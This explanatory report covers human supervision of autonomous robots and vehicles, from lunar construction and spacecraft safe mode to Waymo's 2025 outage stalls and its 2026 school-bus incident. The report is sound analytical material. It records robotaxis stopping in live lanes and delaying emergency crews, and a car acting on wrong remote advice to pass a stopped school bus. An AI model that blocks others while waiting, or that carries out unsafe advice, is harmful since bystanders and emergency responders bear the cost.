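This works for slopes because a rover can measure them and they usually change gradually, but the rover gets no such warning of a thin crust over loose sand.

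Another option is to do nothing when in doubt. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a robot that has no mentor but can always safely decline to act. It experiments only in fairly familiar situations and stops wherever the results are clearly bad. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the robot has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, so it has to keep declining. A mentor could give it a safe way to find out.

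### A mentor on another world

The theorems about mentors assume that an answer arrives before anything else happens. The proof can still hold with a delay if the robot and its surroundings don't change during the wait, because the answer still applies when it arrives and the step only takes longer. This is true of the pad builder's stone, but not of a robot sliding down a slope.

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues also guarantee only that the robot will be nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor whose advice carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at each step has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 steps, and a robot with the same chance would satisfy the theorem. The theorems also require the mentor's behaviour to stay the same throughout, but a real project has several shifts of supervisors, who see less of the site than the robot does and may disagree.

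Finally, reusing an answer assumes that it still applies. Curiosity's wheels wore out as it drove, and a slope that is safe for a new wheel may not be safe for a damaged one. Engineers could add wheel wear to the description of each situation, but in the slope example a fourth feature of the same kind would raise the limit from 216,000 questions to nearly 13 million. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the robot examples before it starts, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. For a lunar robot, many of those examples could come from rehearsals on Earth, as long as the test site resembles the ground on the Moon.

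## When is it safe to stop and wait?

Once a robot has noticed trouble, it needs a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain for a stated time without harm to itself, people or the work. The time matters because most safe states run out. Batteries drain, electronics get too cold and concrete sets. Waiting for help is safe only if

time the safe state lasts > response time + margin

Whether it is safe to stop and wait depends on the longest response time the robot could face, because a single wait that is too long can destroy it. This is why the VIPER lunar rover has to reach a sunlit spot before each two-week loss of contact.

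The margin has to allow for wrong answers, like the first one Curiosity's operators gave when its wheels slipped. At the simulated lunar outpost, each exchange takes about five minutes, and contact soon ends because Earth sets. A robot that got stuck at the very start would receive two answers, and the third would be due almost exactly when contact ended.

If the robot can't stay safe long enough for a human to respond, it has to act by itself. It may need only a reflex (a fixed reaction to a measurement, such as lifting the blade when the load jumps) or a fallback that engineers planned in advance, such as driving to a sunlit spot. Neither requires much intelligence. Stopping to ask a human can substitute for human-level reasoning in the robot unless the robot can't wait and has to work out a remedy that nobody has prepared.

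### How a spacecraft waits

Spacecraft engineers have a well-developed routine for stopping and waiting, called safe mode. Details vary, but a typical solar-powered craft goes through these steps:

1. Its fault protection detects a problem it can't correct, such as a low battery or a repeated computer crash, and cancels the commands in progress.
2. It switches off its instruments and anything else it doesn't need to survive.
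3. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun, using simple sensors that work even if it has lost track of which way it is facing.
4. It sends a slow signal through an antenna with a wide beam and listens for instructions from Earth. If it hears nothing for a set time, it tries its backup radio.

The craft can take all of these steps without diagnosing the fault. It only has to stay powered, warm and reachable while people look for the cause. Waiting works well between planets, where there is nothing to hit and sunlight is constant, and a craft can often wait for weeks. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes deep space as more predictable than the surroundings or surface of a planet.

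Safe mode is dangerous during a landing or when a craft is entering orbit. A craft enters orbit by firing its engine at a particular point on its path, and if it shuts the engine down to be safe, it flies past the planet. This happened to the Japanese probe Akatsuki at Venus in December 2010. Its engine malfunctioned less than three minutes into a 12-minute burn, so the probe shut it down and went into safe mode. It took another five years to get into orbit. Continuing the burn might not have worked either, because the engine was already failing.

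A landing on Mars leaves even less time to wait. It takes about seven minutes, and when Perseverance landed in 2021, its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth. A lander that cancelled its commands halfway down would crash before anyone on Earth knew it had a problem.

Engineers therefore turn off or loosen many of the safe-mode triggers before such manoeuvres. They program the craft to switch to backup equipment and carry on, and they rehearse as many faults as they can think of. The craft relies on reflexes and planned fallbacks, and the mission may be lost if neither covers a fault.

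Some surface missions have a milder form of the same problem. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* argues that short missions must be able to recover from safe mode by themselves, or act early enough to avoid it. One example is a Mercury lander that would work through the night with no contact with Earth for six weeks.

### A protective response that broke a satellite

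A robot may have to move in order to stop, and it can make the wrong movement. Japan lost its X-ray observatory Hitomi this way on 26 March 2016, about five weeks after launch.

Hitomi had just turned towards a new target. Its software wrongly calculated that it was still rotating, at about 21.7 degrees an hour. A star-tracking camera could have corrected the error, but the software rejected the camera's readings because they differed too much from its own estimate. To cancel the nonexistent rotation, the satellite spun up its reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other way, and this made it rotate for real. At 21.7 degrees an hour, a satellite turns through a right angle in just over four hours, enough to point its solar panels away from the Sun.

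As the wheels approached their limit, Hitomi switched to a protective mode that used thrusters to stop the rotation. But operators had uploaded incorrect thruster settings a few weeks earlier, so the thrusters made the spacecraft spin faster, until its solar panels broke off. A month later, Japan's space agency gave up trying to save it.

A better automatic check and a properly tested fallback would probably have saved Hitomi, without human-level reasoning. Comparing its estimate with an independent measurement of the Sun's direction could have exposed the first error, and testing the new settings could have caught the second.

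Hitomi could not easily have gotten help from the ground. It was in a low orbit with only short periods of contact with its ground stations, and nothing prompted its software to request help because it treated its own estimate as correct. A safe state should therefore depend on as few of the robot's estimates as possible. The pad builder can reach a safe state by cutting power to its wheels and blade, which works even if its position estimate is wrong. A satellite has no equivalent because it keeps rotating when its motors stop.

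### Flying on Titan

An aircraft drains its battery if it hovers while waiting, so it has to land before requesting help. NASA's Dragonfly, a car-sized rotorcraft planned to launch no earlier than 2028, will face this problem on Saturn's moon Titan.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) uses a signal delay of 9,521 seconds, or about 2 hours and 39 minutes, for a buoy on Titan. With that delay, if Dragonfly got into trouble at the start of a half-hour flight, an answer would arrive more than two hours after the flight was due to end.

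The framework gives each mission an autonomy score that rises with the delay, and separately compares the delay with how fast events unfold. The score is higher for controlling the buoy's temperature (0.796) than for landing on Mars (0.585), even though the buoy can presumably drift for a while and a lander cannot pause at all. The delay alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a robot has to decide for itself.

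Dragonfly's designers have planned a fallback for the hardest part, finding somewhere to land. The aircraft can fly ahead to inspect a possible site and then return to a known one. People on Earth can study the data before sending the aircraft to the new site on a later flight. Once it has landed, a nuclear power source recharges its battery, and it can wait for days. So it needs full autonomy for minutes at a time, with reflexes to keep it stable and a known place to land, and people can do the broader reasoning between flights.

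A rover can stop when its navigation fails, but a helicopter in flight still has to land. Perseverance's helicopter, Ingenuity, made its last flight in January 2024 over sand with so few features that its navigation camera had little to track. It hit the ground hard and damaged its rotor blades, which ended its mission. Perseverance had the same kind of tracking failure on a featureless slope later that year, but it could stop.

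### A lander with a limited battery

A robot that runs on a battery it can't recharge uses up part of its working life whenever it waits. NASA has studied one such robot, a lander that would dig for signs of life on Jupiter's moon Europa. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the lander would choose a spot, dig about 10 centimetres down, take at least three samples from the trench and analyse them, all within about 20 days. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander* (Chien, de la Croix and colleagues, 2022) gives an expected lifetime of about 30 days.

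*AI Space Cortex* (2025) explains that the lander could talk to Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit that Europa makes around Jupiter. That leaves about 45 hours without contact. If the lander stopped just as contact ended, it would wait more than 46 hours for instructions, including the signal's round trip of at least 70 minutes but not the time people on Earth would need to decide what to do. One such wait would take almost a tenth of a 20-day mission, and five would take nearly half. A stopped lander uses less power than one that is digging, but it still has to run its computer and keep itself warm.

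The lander might survive each wait and still fail to finish its work, so the margin in the comparison has to include the energy needed for the remaining tasks. Early in the mission, the lander could stop and ask about an awkward patch of ice, but with two days of battery left, it would do better to take whatever sample it could reach.

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a software prototype for a Europa lander mission. The lander would be too far away to rely on human control and would have to cope with long breaks in communication (Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, 2023, *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*). *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* combines the prototype with a program that schedules and carries out tasks. The method draws on decision theory, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability.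 In simulations, the combined system successfully directed the lander through a set of realistic surface scenarios. Engineers have also tested a lander prototype on a glacier in Alaska.

This goes beyond a planned fallback because the software can create a schedule that nobody wrote in advance. But the tasks are familiar, so it is still far from human-level reasoning. If the digging tool jammed in a way the engineers hadn't foreseen, the software couldn't be expected to invent a repair. It could send a request for help and do other work in the meantime, such as analysing a sample it had already collected, so less time would be lost to each wait.

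### Work that cannot stop halfway

The pad builder can leave a stone where it is as long as its power lasts. It has much less time if it stops halfway through laying a surface that hardens. On Earth, builders try to pour each batch of concrete before the previous one has set, because otherwise the two may bond poorly and leave a weak joint.

Suppose the pad builder is laying a material that has to be joined to the next strip within an hour, and that it can survive for 50 hours in the dark, as VIPER can. Whether it can wait depends on both the task and the link:

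| Time until an answer comes | Stopped at a stone, in the dark | Stopped halfway through a strip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (Moon, Earth in view) | Safe | Safe |
| 1 day (Mars, one exchange a day) | Safe | The joint is weak |
| 13.4 days (Moon, Earth out of view) | The robot freezes | The robot freezes and the joint is weak |

Builders on Earth prepare for interruptions by choosing where a concrete pour may end, then shaping and reinforcing that edge so the next section can join it. The pad-building robot could do the same if it always had enough material and power to reach the next planned joint. It would then need to finish a strip without help, but it wouldn't need to understand what caused the problem.

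Lifting is similar, because a crane that stops with a beam in the air has to keep holding it. The European Union's machinery safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a load can't creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly if the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine. A mechanical brake that grips when the power goes off can meet this requirement without any software. The brake keeps the beam from falling, but a structure that needs the beam for support may remain unstable until someone installs the beam.

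The robot needs broader reasoning when it can't use the planned stopping point, for instance because the ground under a half-finished strip has started to sink. It would then have to choose between leaving a weak joint, removing wet material and carrying on over bad ground. A supervisor on Earth could decide this in five minutes if contact were good, but on Mars the material would have set before anyone saw the problem.

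### When hundreds of robots ask at once

Robots that share a site can also all stop at the same time. The best record of the consequences comes from robotaxis in San Francisco, where a power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the state regulator that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and that it waits for an answer. The answer usually comes quickly. Between noon and 11 pm that day, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area.

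The city's account, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), fills in what happened on the streets. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already out, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
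| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in more than 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. People had to fetch cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary is a count of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

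Many of the waiting cars could presumably have crossed but needed a person to confirm first, and too few people were available to answer. More intelligence on board would not have helped them much as long as the rules required them to wait.

Waits can grow long quickly when requests arrive faster than remote assistants can answer them. Suppose assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend service, it reaches 550. A car that requests help at that point waits nearly 14 minutes, even though each answer takes no longer than usual. The real rates are unknown, because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

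Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor handling of the queue can make such delays worse. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Damage to the phone network may also have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and Lightsource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly blamed the outage's effect on local connections.

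A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but still harm other people. The city's emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Another stopped car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has reached a safe condition.

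Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

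Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says that cars in such a region no longer need to ask about dark lights. One human judgment can thus replace hundreds of separate answers. But the cars also lose a check at each junction, so how well the change works depends on how well they handle dark lights without it.

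Later incidents had other causes. In July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Once the batteries died, waiting was no longer a safe state. On 18 November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping service early is a crude fallback, but it keeps the cars off the road when a storm hits.

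Robots on a lunar building site would share the same light, dust, software and radio link, so they could easily all stop at once. If 20 of them did and one supervisor spent five minutes on each, the last would wait 100 minutes, 20 times as long as a robot that stopped alone. The response time in the comparison has to include the time spent in this queue. A team with too few supervisors needs robots that can wait longer, or a single instruction that is safe for all of them.

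### What European law asks of remote supervision

The EU machinery regulation's rules for remote supervision are close to stop-and-ask. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines that companies sell or first use in the European Union, so it would apply to a pad builder on a European building site but not to one on the Moon. It generally excludes road vehicles such as robotaxis.

The European Union defines a "supervisory function" as remote surveillance that is not permanent, through a device that receives information or alerts and lets a person give limited orders. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery has to have this function, with the following restrictions:

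- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The machine must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and its protective devices are working.
- The information must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing and where.
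- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The regulation requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions even while a supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure or be able to detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. The supervisor is thus an addition to the machine's automatic safety functions. This makes sense, because a person who watches only occasionally can't be relied on to stop a machine before it hits someone.

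Under the limits on orders, a supervisor could stop the pad builder at the stone or back it away to a safe position, but steering the blade round the stone appears to go beyond the supervisory function. To do that, the supervisor would probably have to switch to remote control, which has its own rules. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time.

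The requirement to warn of unforeseen situations is also hard to meet. The failure detectors described earlier missed or caught late more than a third of failures on new tasks, and engineers can't list unforeseen situations in advance to test for them. Under the regulation, if current technology can't meet an objective, manufacturers should come as close as they can.

The rules on the supervisory function set no maximum response time or limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A company could meet them on an ordinary day and still have Waymo's problem of too many machines waiting for too few people. The ban on operating without active supervision also seems to assume that a machine can always stop safely. This is usually true on a building site, but the ban would be wrong for an aircraft in flight or a lunar robot that has to reach sunlight before dark.

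Robots that learn on the job may face stricter checks. The regulation's highest-risk category includes machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and change their own behaviour. A robot that learned from its supervisor's answers which ground was safe could fall into this category.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the machinery regulation. Until then, the existing health and safety requirements apply in full.

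## Can a distant person give the right answer?

A robot that stops in time and can wait safely still depends on its supervisor's answer. The supervisor has to understand the problem from the data the robot can send, and the robot has to be physically able to do what the supervisor decides. When the pad builder stops at a stone, the supervisor has to tell from a few pictures and a record of the load on the blade whether the stone is loose or the tip of a boulder. The robot then has to deal with it using only its blade.

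### Supervisors out of practice

The more reliable a robot is, the less practice its supervisors get at handling its failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest.

Bainbridge argues that people are badly prepared for these tasks. Their manual skills fade when they stop using them, so a once-expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. They also forget how the machinery behaves, because people learn this by trying things and seeing what happens. Later supervisors of an automated plant lack the years of running it by hand that the first ones could draw on. And nobody can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

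Stop-and-ask solves the attention problem if the robot reliably raises the alarm, but the supervisor still has to work out what has been happening. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. At the simulated lunar outpost described earlier, a flight controller had 5 minutes to review a request. If the controller needed 15 minutes, an answer would take about 909 seconds. Earth set 925 seconds after work began, so the robot would get its answer in time only if it ran into trouble in the first 16 seconds.

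Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. If one of the pad builder's wheel motors starts to fail, the steering software may compensate so well that the robot keeps driving straight. The supervisor then sees nothing wrong until the software can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes like this and to fail in obvious ways.

Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but do worse under time pressure. This is more encouraging for robots that can wait. The engineers who traced Perseverance's brake fault had weeks to do it while the rover was parked.

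### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Later experiments tested part of Bainbridge's argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend what they call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

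Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and again by the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means they were exactly opposite.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
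|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of more automation is clearer than the harm. Only five of the nine studies of takeovers found that more automation made them worse, and most of the 18 experiments used students. The study that found the largest loss of awareness, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, is also the closest to remote robot work. People controlled a simulated robotic arm, and with more automation they performed better in routine operation and had a lighter workload, but understood less of what was going on.

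Takeover performance fell most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90, although only two of them appear to have measured it. If the finding holds, the pad builder's supervisor should see the evidence and choose what to do, instead of approving the software's choice.

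Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the idea that more automation brings trade-offs. They tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness improved with more automation, which had no detectable effect on how well they handled failures.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values, and the experiment may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators also felt more out of touch when the software did more. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work.

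For remote robots, both sides may be right about different kinds of trouble. A stone in the robot's path is like the failed valve, because the robot's software still works and can help the supervisor understand the problem. The satellite Hitomi had the other kind of trouble, because its software calculated the satellite's rotation incorrectly and would have misled anyone who relied on it.

People may also not notice how much awareness they have lost. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study in which drivers using automation overestimated how ready they were to respond and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

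### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly, asked a person for help and got the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, gives the sequence:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to wait.
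2. The Waymo car, which was empty, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.
3. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it.

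Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March, and it did not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants only give advice, which the car can reject. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, similarly assured the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and asks whether the assistant was looking at an outdated picture. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres, so an ordinary delay seems unlikely to explain the assistant's answer.

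A month earlier, Waymo had filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In it, the company said that its software sometimes let cars that had stopped for a school bus set off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo had already updated the software on every affected car. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that update, and that NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate.

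So the car may have been least able to reject bad advice on the subject where it needed help. Stop-and-ask generally has this problem, because a robot usually asks about things it can't judge well by itself.

### What space engineers expect from people

Some people who build space robots worry as much about human mistakes as about robot mistakes. *Robot, Take the Joystick* (Smith, Mott and Williams, November 2023) reports interviews with five professionals from five companies about how much autonomy space robots should have. Most were managers or executives with engineering backgrounds, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Five interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are in the industry.

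The interviewees expected robots to become more autonomous, with people setting goals and stepping in when something unexpected happened. One thought people would always be needed because they can sometimes understand a situation more completely than a computer. Another wanted people on the ground to check that what a satellite's sensors detect is really there.

They were less keen on people taking the controls. One feared operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another distrusted the decisions of operators who had not yet developed a feel for how objects move in space. Direct control is therefore a less dependable fallback than it seems, because the supervisor of a reliable robot would rarely practise it.

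Designers also made some choices for non-technical reasons. One company let people abort an operation to make customers and operators more comfortable, although aborting at the wrong moment could increase the danger. Another gave astronauts tasks the system didn't need them for, so they would feel involved in the mission.

Smith and colleagues recommend that engineers keep people as supervisors but have software check human decisions too, especially when the person is under stress or has less information than the robot about what is happening.

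### Checking an answer before it does harm

Better displays would help supervisors catch up. Bainbridge advises against making operators switch between screens for a single decision, and warns that a display designed for normal work can hide the start of a problem. For the stone, one screen could combine the pictures, the load on the blade over the past minute and the robot's last few movements. But the benefit is limited. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between people's awareness and performance.

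Supervisors can also ask for evidence that isn't on the screen. For example, they can tell the robot to nudge a stone gently, stop at a low load and send back the result, which takes one more exchange with Earth. If the robot asks only "is this stone loose?", a busy supervisor may simply pick yes or no instead of requesting the test, so "I can't tell" should always be an option.

A second supervisor catches most careless mistakes but not those caused by a picture that would mislead anyone. Suppose a supervisor gets one answer in 100 wrong, and half of those errors are careless while the rest come from misleading pictures. If a second supervisor has to agree before the robot moves, nearly all the careless errors disappear but the others remain, so the error rate falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. To reduce it further, the second supervisor needs different evidence, such as a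 view from another camera.

This is easier to arrange for a few lunar robots than for robotaxis. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

Simulating a command before sending it can show that the robot's arm would hit its own body or that a route crosses a steep slope, but not that a boulder missing from the model is in the way. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a stone is loose can still simulate a gentle push for both cases. If the push is harmless either way, the robot can go ahead before anyone knows whether the stone is loose.

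Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the systems that fail least may need the most training, because they get so little experience handling failures on the job.

The robot can make the last check itself. Bainbridge suggests checking the effects of people's actions instead of the steps they take, since there may be several good ways to reach the same result. A pad builder told to push the stone can do so without checking whether the supervisor is right, as long as it stops if the load rises too high or the stone doesn't move. A similar limit stopped Curiosity when its operators' first answer to a slipping problem was wrong.

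Engineers can also make it harder for an instruction to start a movement than to stop one. In Austin, a rule could have kept the car in place until its own cameras no longer detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. But a false detection could then leave a car blocking the road. Even an order to stop needs checking when stopping is dangerous, as in the interviewee's example of the abort button.

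A robot with too much power to refuse commands would lose some of the benefit of human help. On the featureless slope where Perseverance couldn't track its own movement, people had to switch off a safety rule to get it across. A sensible compromise would let people override a refusal only after a second person had reviewed the reason for it.

### The heat probe that couldn't dig

Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough, as engineers found with a stuck probe on Mars. NASA's InSight lander carried a heat probe, nicknamed the mole, from the German Aerospace Center. The mole was a spike about 40 centimetres long with a hammer inside, designed to drive itself at least 3 metres into the ground, pulling a line of temperature sensors behind it. It began hammering on 28 February 2019 but soon stopped making progress, with part of it still above the surface.

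Each hammer stroke drove the mole down but also made it recoil. The designers had expected loose soil to flow around the mole and hold it in place through friction. Instead, the soil at the landing site clumped together and left a gap around the mole, so it bounced on the spot.

The engineers couldn't see this at first because the mole's housing was in the way. They used the lander's robotic arm to lift it aside, studied the pictures and tried out remedies on a replica on Earth. The arm's gripper couldn't hold the mole, so they had to work with its small scoop:

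- They pressed the scoop onto the soil beside the hole to make the walls collapse, which had little effect.
- They pushed it sideways against the mole, pinning it to the edge of the hole to supply the missing friction. In October 2019 the mole started to dig again, but later that month it backed about halfway out of the ground.
- In 2020 they pressed on the top of the mole to stop it from bouncing out, taking care not to damage the sensor line attached there. It slowly sank into the ground.
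- They scraped soil into the hole and pressed it down, hoping that the mole could now dig unaided.

On 9 January 2021, the mole made 500 more strokes without getting any deeper, and the team gave up. Its top was only 2 or 3 centimetres below the surface.

This was impressive remote problem-solving. People millions of kilometres away explained the soil's unexpected behaviour and got the whole mole underground with the help of a scoop that wasn't designed for the job. But the scoop couldn't follow the mole down, and the soil alone didn't give the mole enough grip.

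A robot with human-level reasoning on board would have faced the same limit, because it would have had the same arm, scoop and soil. It might have tried the same ideas in weeks instead of nearly two years, since it wouldn't have had to wait for people to plan each attempt and study the result.

### Stuck inside a reactor

Operators at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan couldn't free a stuck robot, even though they were connected to it by cable with almost no signal delay. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had sent the small tracked robot into the containment vessel of Unit 2 in February 2017 to look beneath the reactor. The robot had a tail-like camera that it could raise over its body, and it was designed to right itself if it tipped over.

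Neither feature helped when debris on the rail the robot was following jammed one of its tracks and stopped it a few metres short of its goal. The operators couldn't free the track, and radiation prevented anyone from going in to clear it, so they cut the cable and left the robot there.

A week earlier, they had sent in another robot to clean the rail, but they had to withdraw it after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera. With more time it might have cleared the way, but its operators couldn't have guided it without usable pictures.

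Engineers solved the problem in January 2018 by pushing a long telescopic pipe into the vessel and lowering a camera from its end. This let them see debris beneath the reactor without driving anything along the rail.

Replacing a tool took about a year at Fukushima, even though engineers could bring new equipment to the site. On the Moon, it would take another launch. A robot building a landing pad with only a blade can push a loose stone aside, but if the stone is the tip of a large boulder, its supervisors may have to move the pad. An arm that could dig, drill or attach a cable would give them more options.

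## What do waiting and supervision cost?

Even a correct answer can come too late or take too much of somebody's time to be useful. Each request leaves the robot idle for some hours and takes some working hours from the people who respond. Stop-and-ask is practical only if both amounts of time stay small compared with the work the robot gets done.

### The share of time a robot works

If a robot works for T hours on average before it needs help, and its response time, including any wait for contact, is W hours, the share of time it spends working is

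T / (T + W)

Two plausible response times show how much the wait matters: 15 minutes for a robot on the Moon while Earth is in view, and 24 hours for a robot on Mars with one exchange a day.

| Work between requests | Working share, 15-minute response | Working share, 24-hour response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4% |
| 10 hours | 98% | 29% |
| 100 hours | 99.8% | 81% |

A lunar pad builder that already works for ten hours between requests would gain about 2 per cent in output if engineers made it ten times more independent. The same improvement on Mars would let the robot do 2.7 times as much work. To spend 98 per cent of its time working there, it would have to go 40 days between requests.

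The formula assumes that the robot could otherwise work around the clock. If it has to stop at night to recharge, it loses almost no working time by sending a request at dusk and getting the answer by morning.

W must also be the average wait, which can be very different from the usual one. Suppose the lunar robot gets nine out of ten answers within 15 minutes, but makes the tenth request as Earth sets and waits 13.4 days for a reply. The average wait is then over 32 hours, and the robot works only 24 per cent of the time.

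Faults in the robot itself can also cause long waits. NASA (2026) announced on 19 November that engineers were investigating separate technical problems with the Perseverance rover and the Mars orbiter Odyssey. Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that an antenna problem had halted the rover's science and that the team hoped to resume it by the end of the month. A ten-day stop loses as much time as 960 stops of 15 minutes.

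### How many robots one person can supervise

Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* describes how a robot's effectiveness falls the longer its operator ignores it. A robot steered by hand can be very effective, but it becomes useless almost as soon as the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective, but its performance stays the same when it is ignored. A robot that follows waypoints falls somewhere in between. Crandall and Goodrich point out that neglect works like signal delay. An operator who turns to another robot adds a delay to the first robot's control, so the same remedies help with both.

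Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. For a robot that stops and asks, this is roughly T. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle, and a common estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / attention time + 1

If a robot works for ten hours between requests and each request takes ten minutes of attention, the estimate is 61 robots. But this requires the robots to take turns perfectly and the supervisor never to rest. A more realistic plan keeps the supervisor busy 70 per cent of the time. With a 15-minute response, each robot makes one request every 615 minutes, so one person can serve

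0.7 × 615 / 10 ≈ 43 robots

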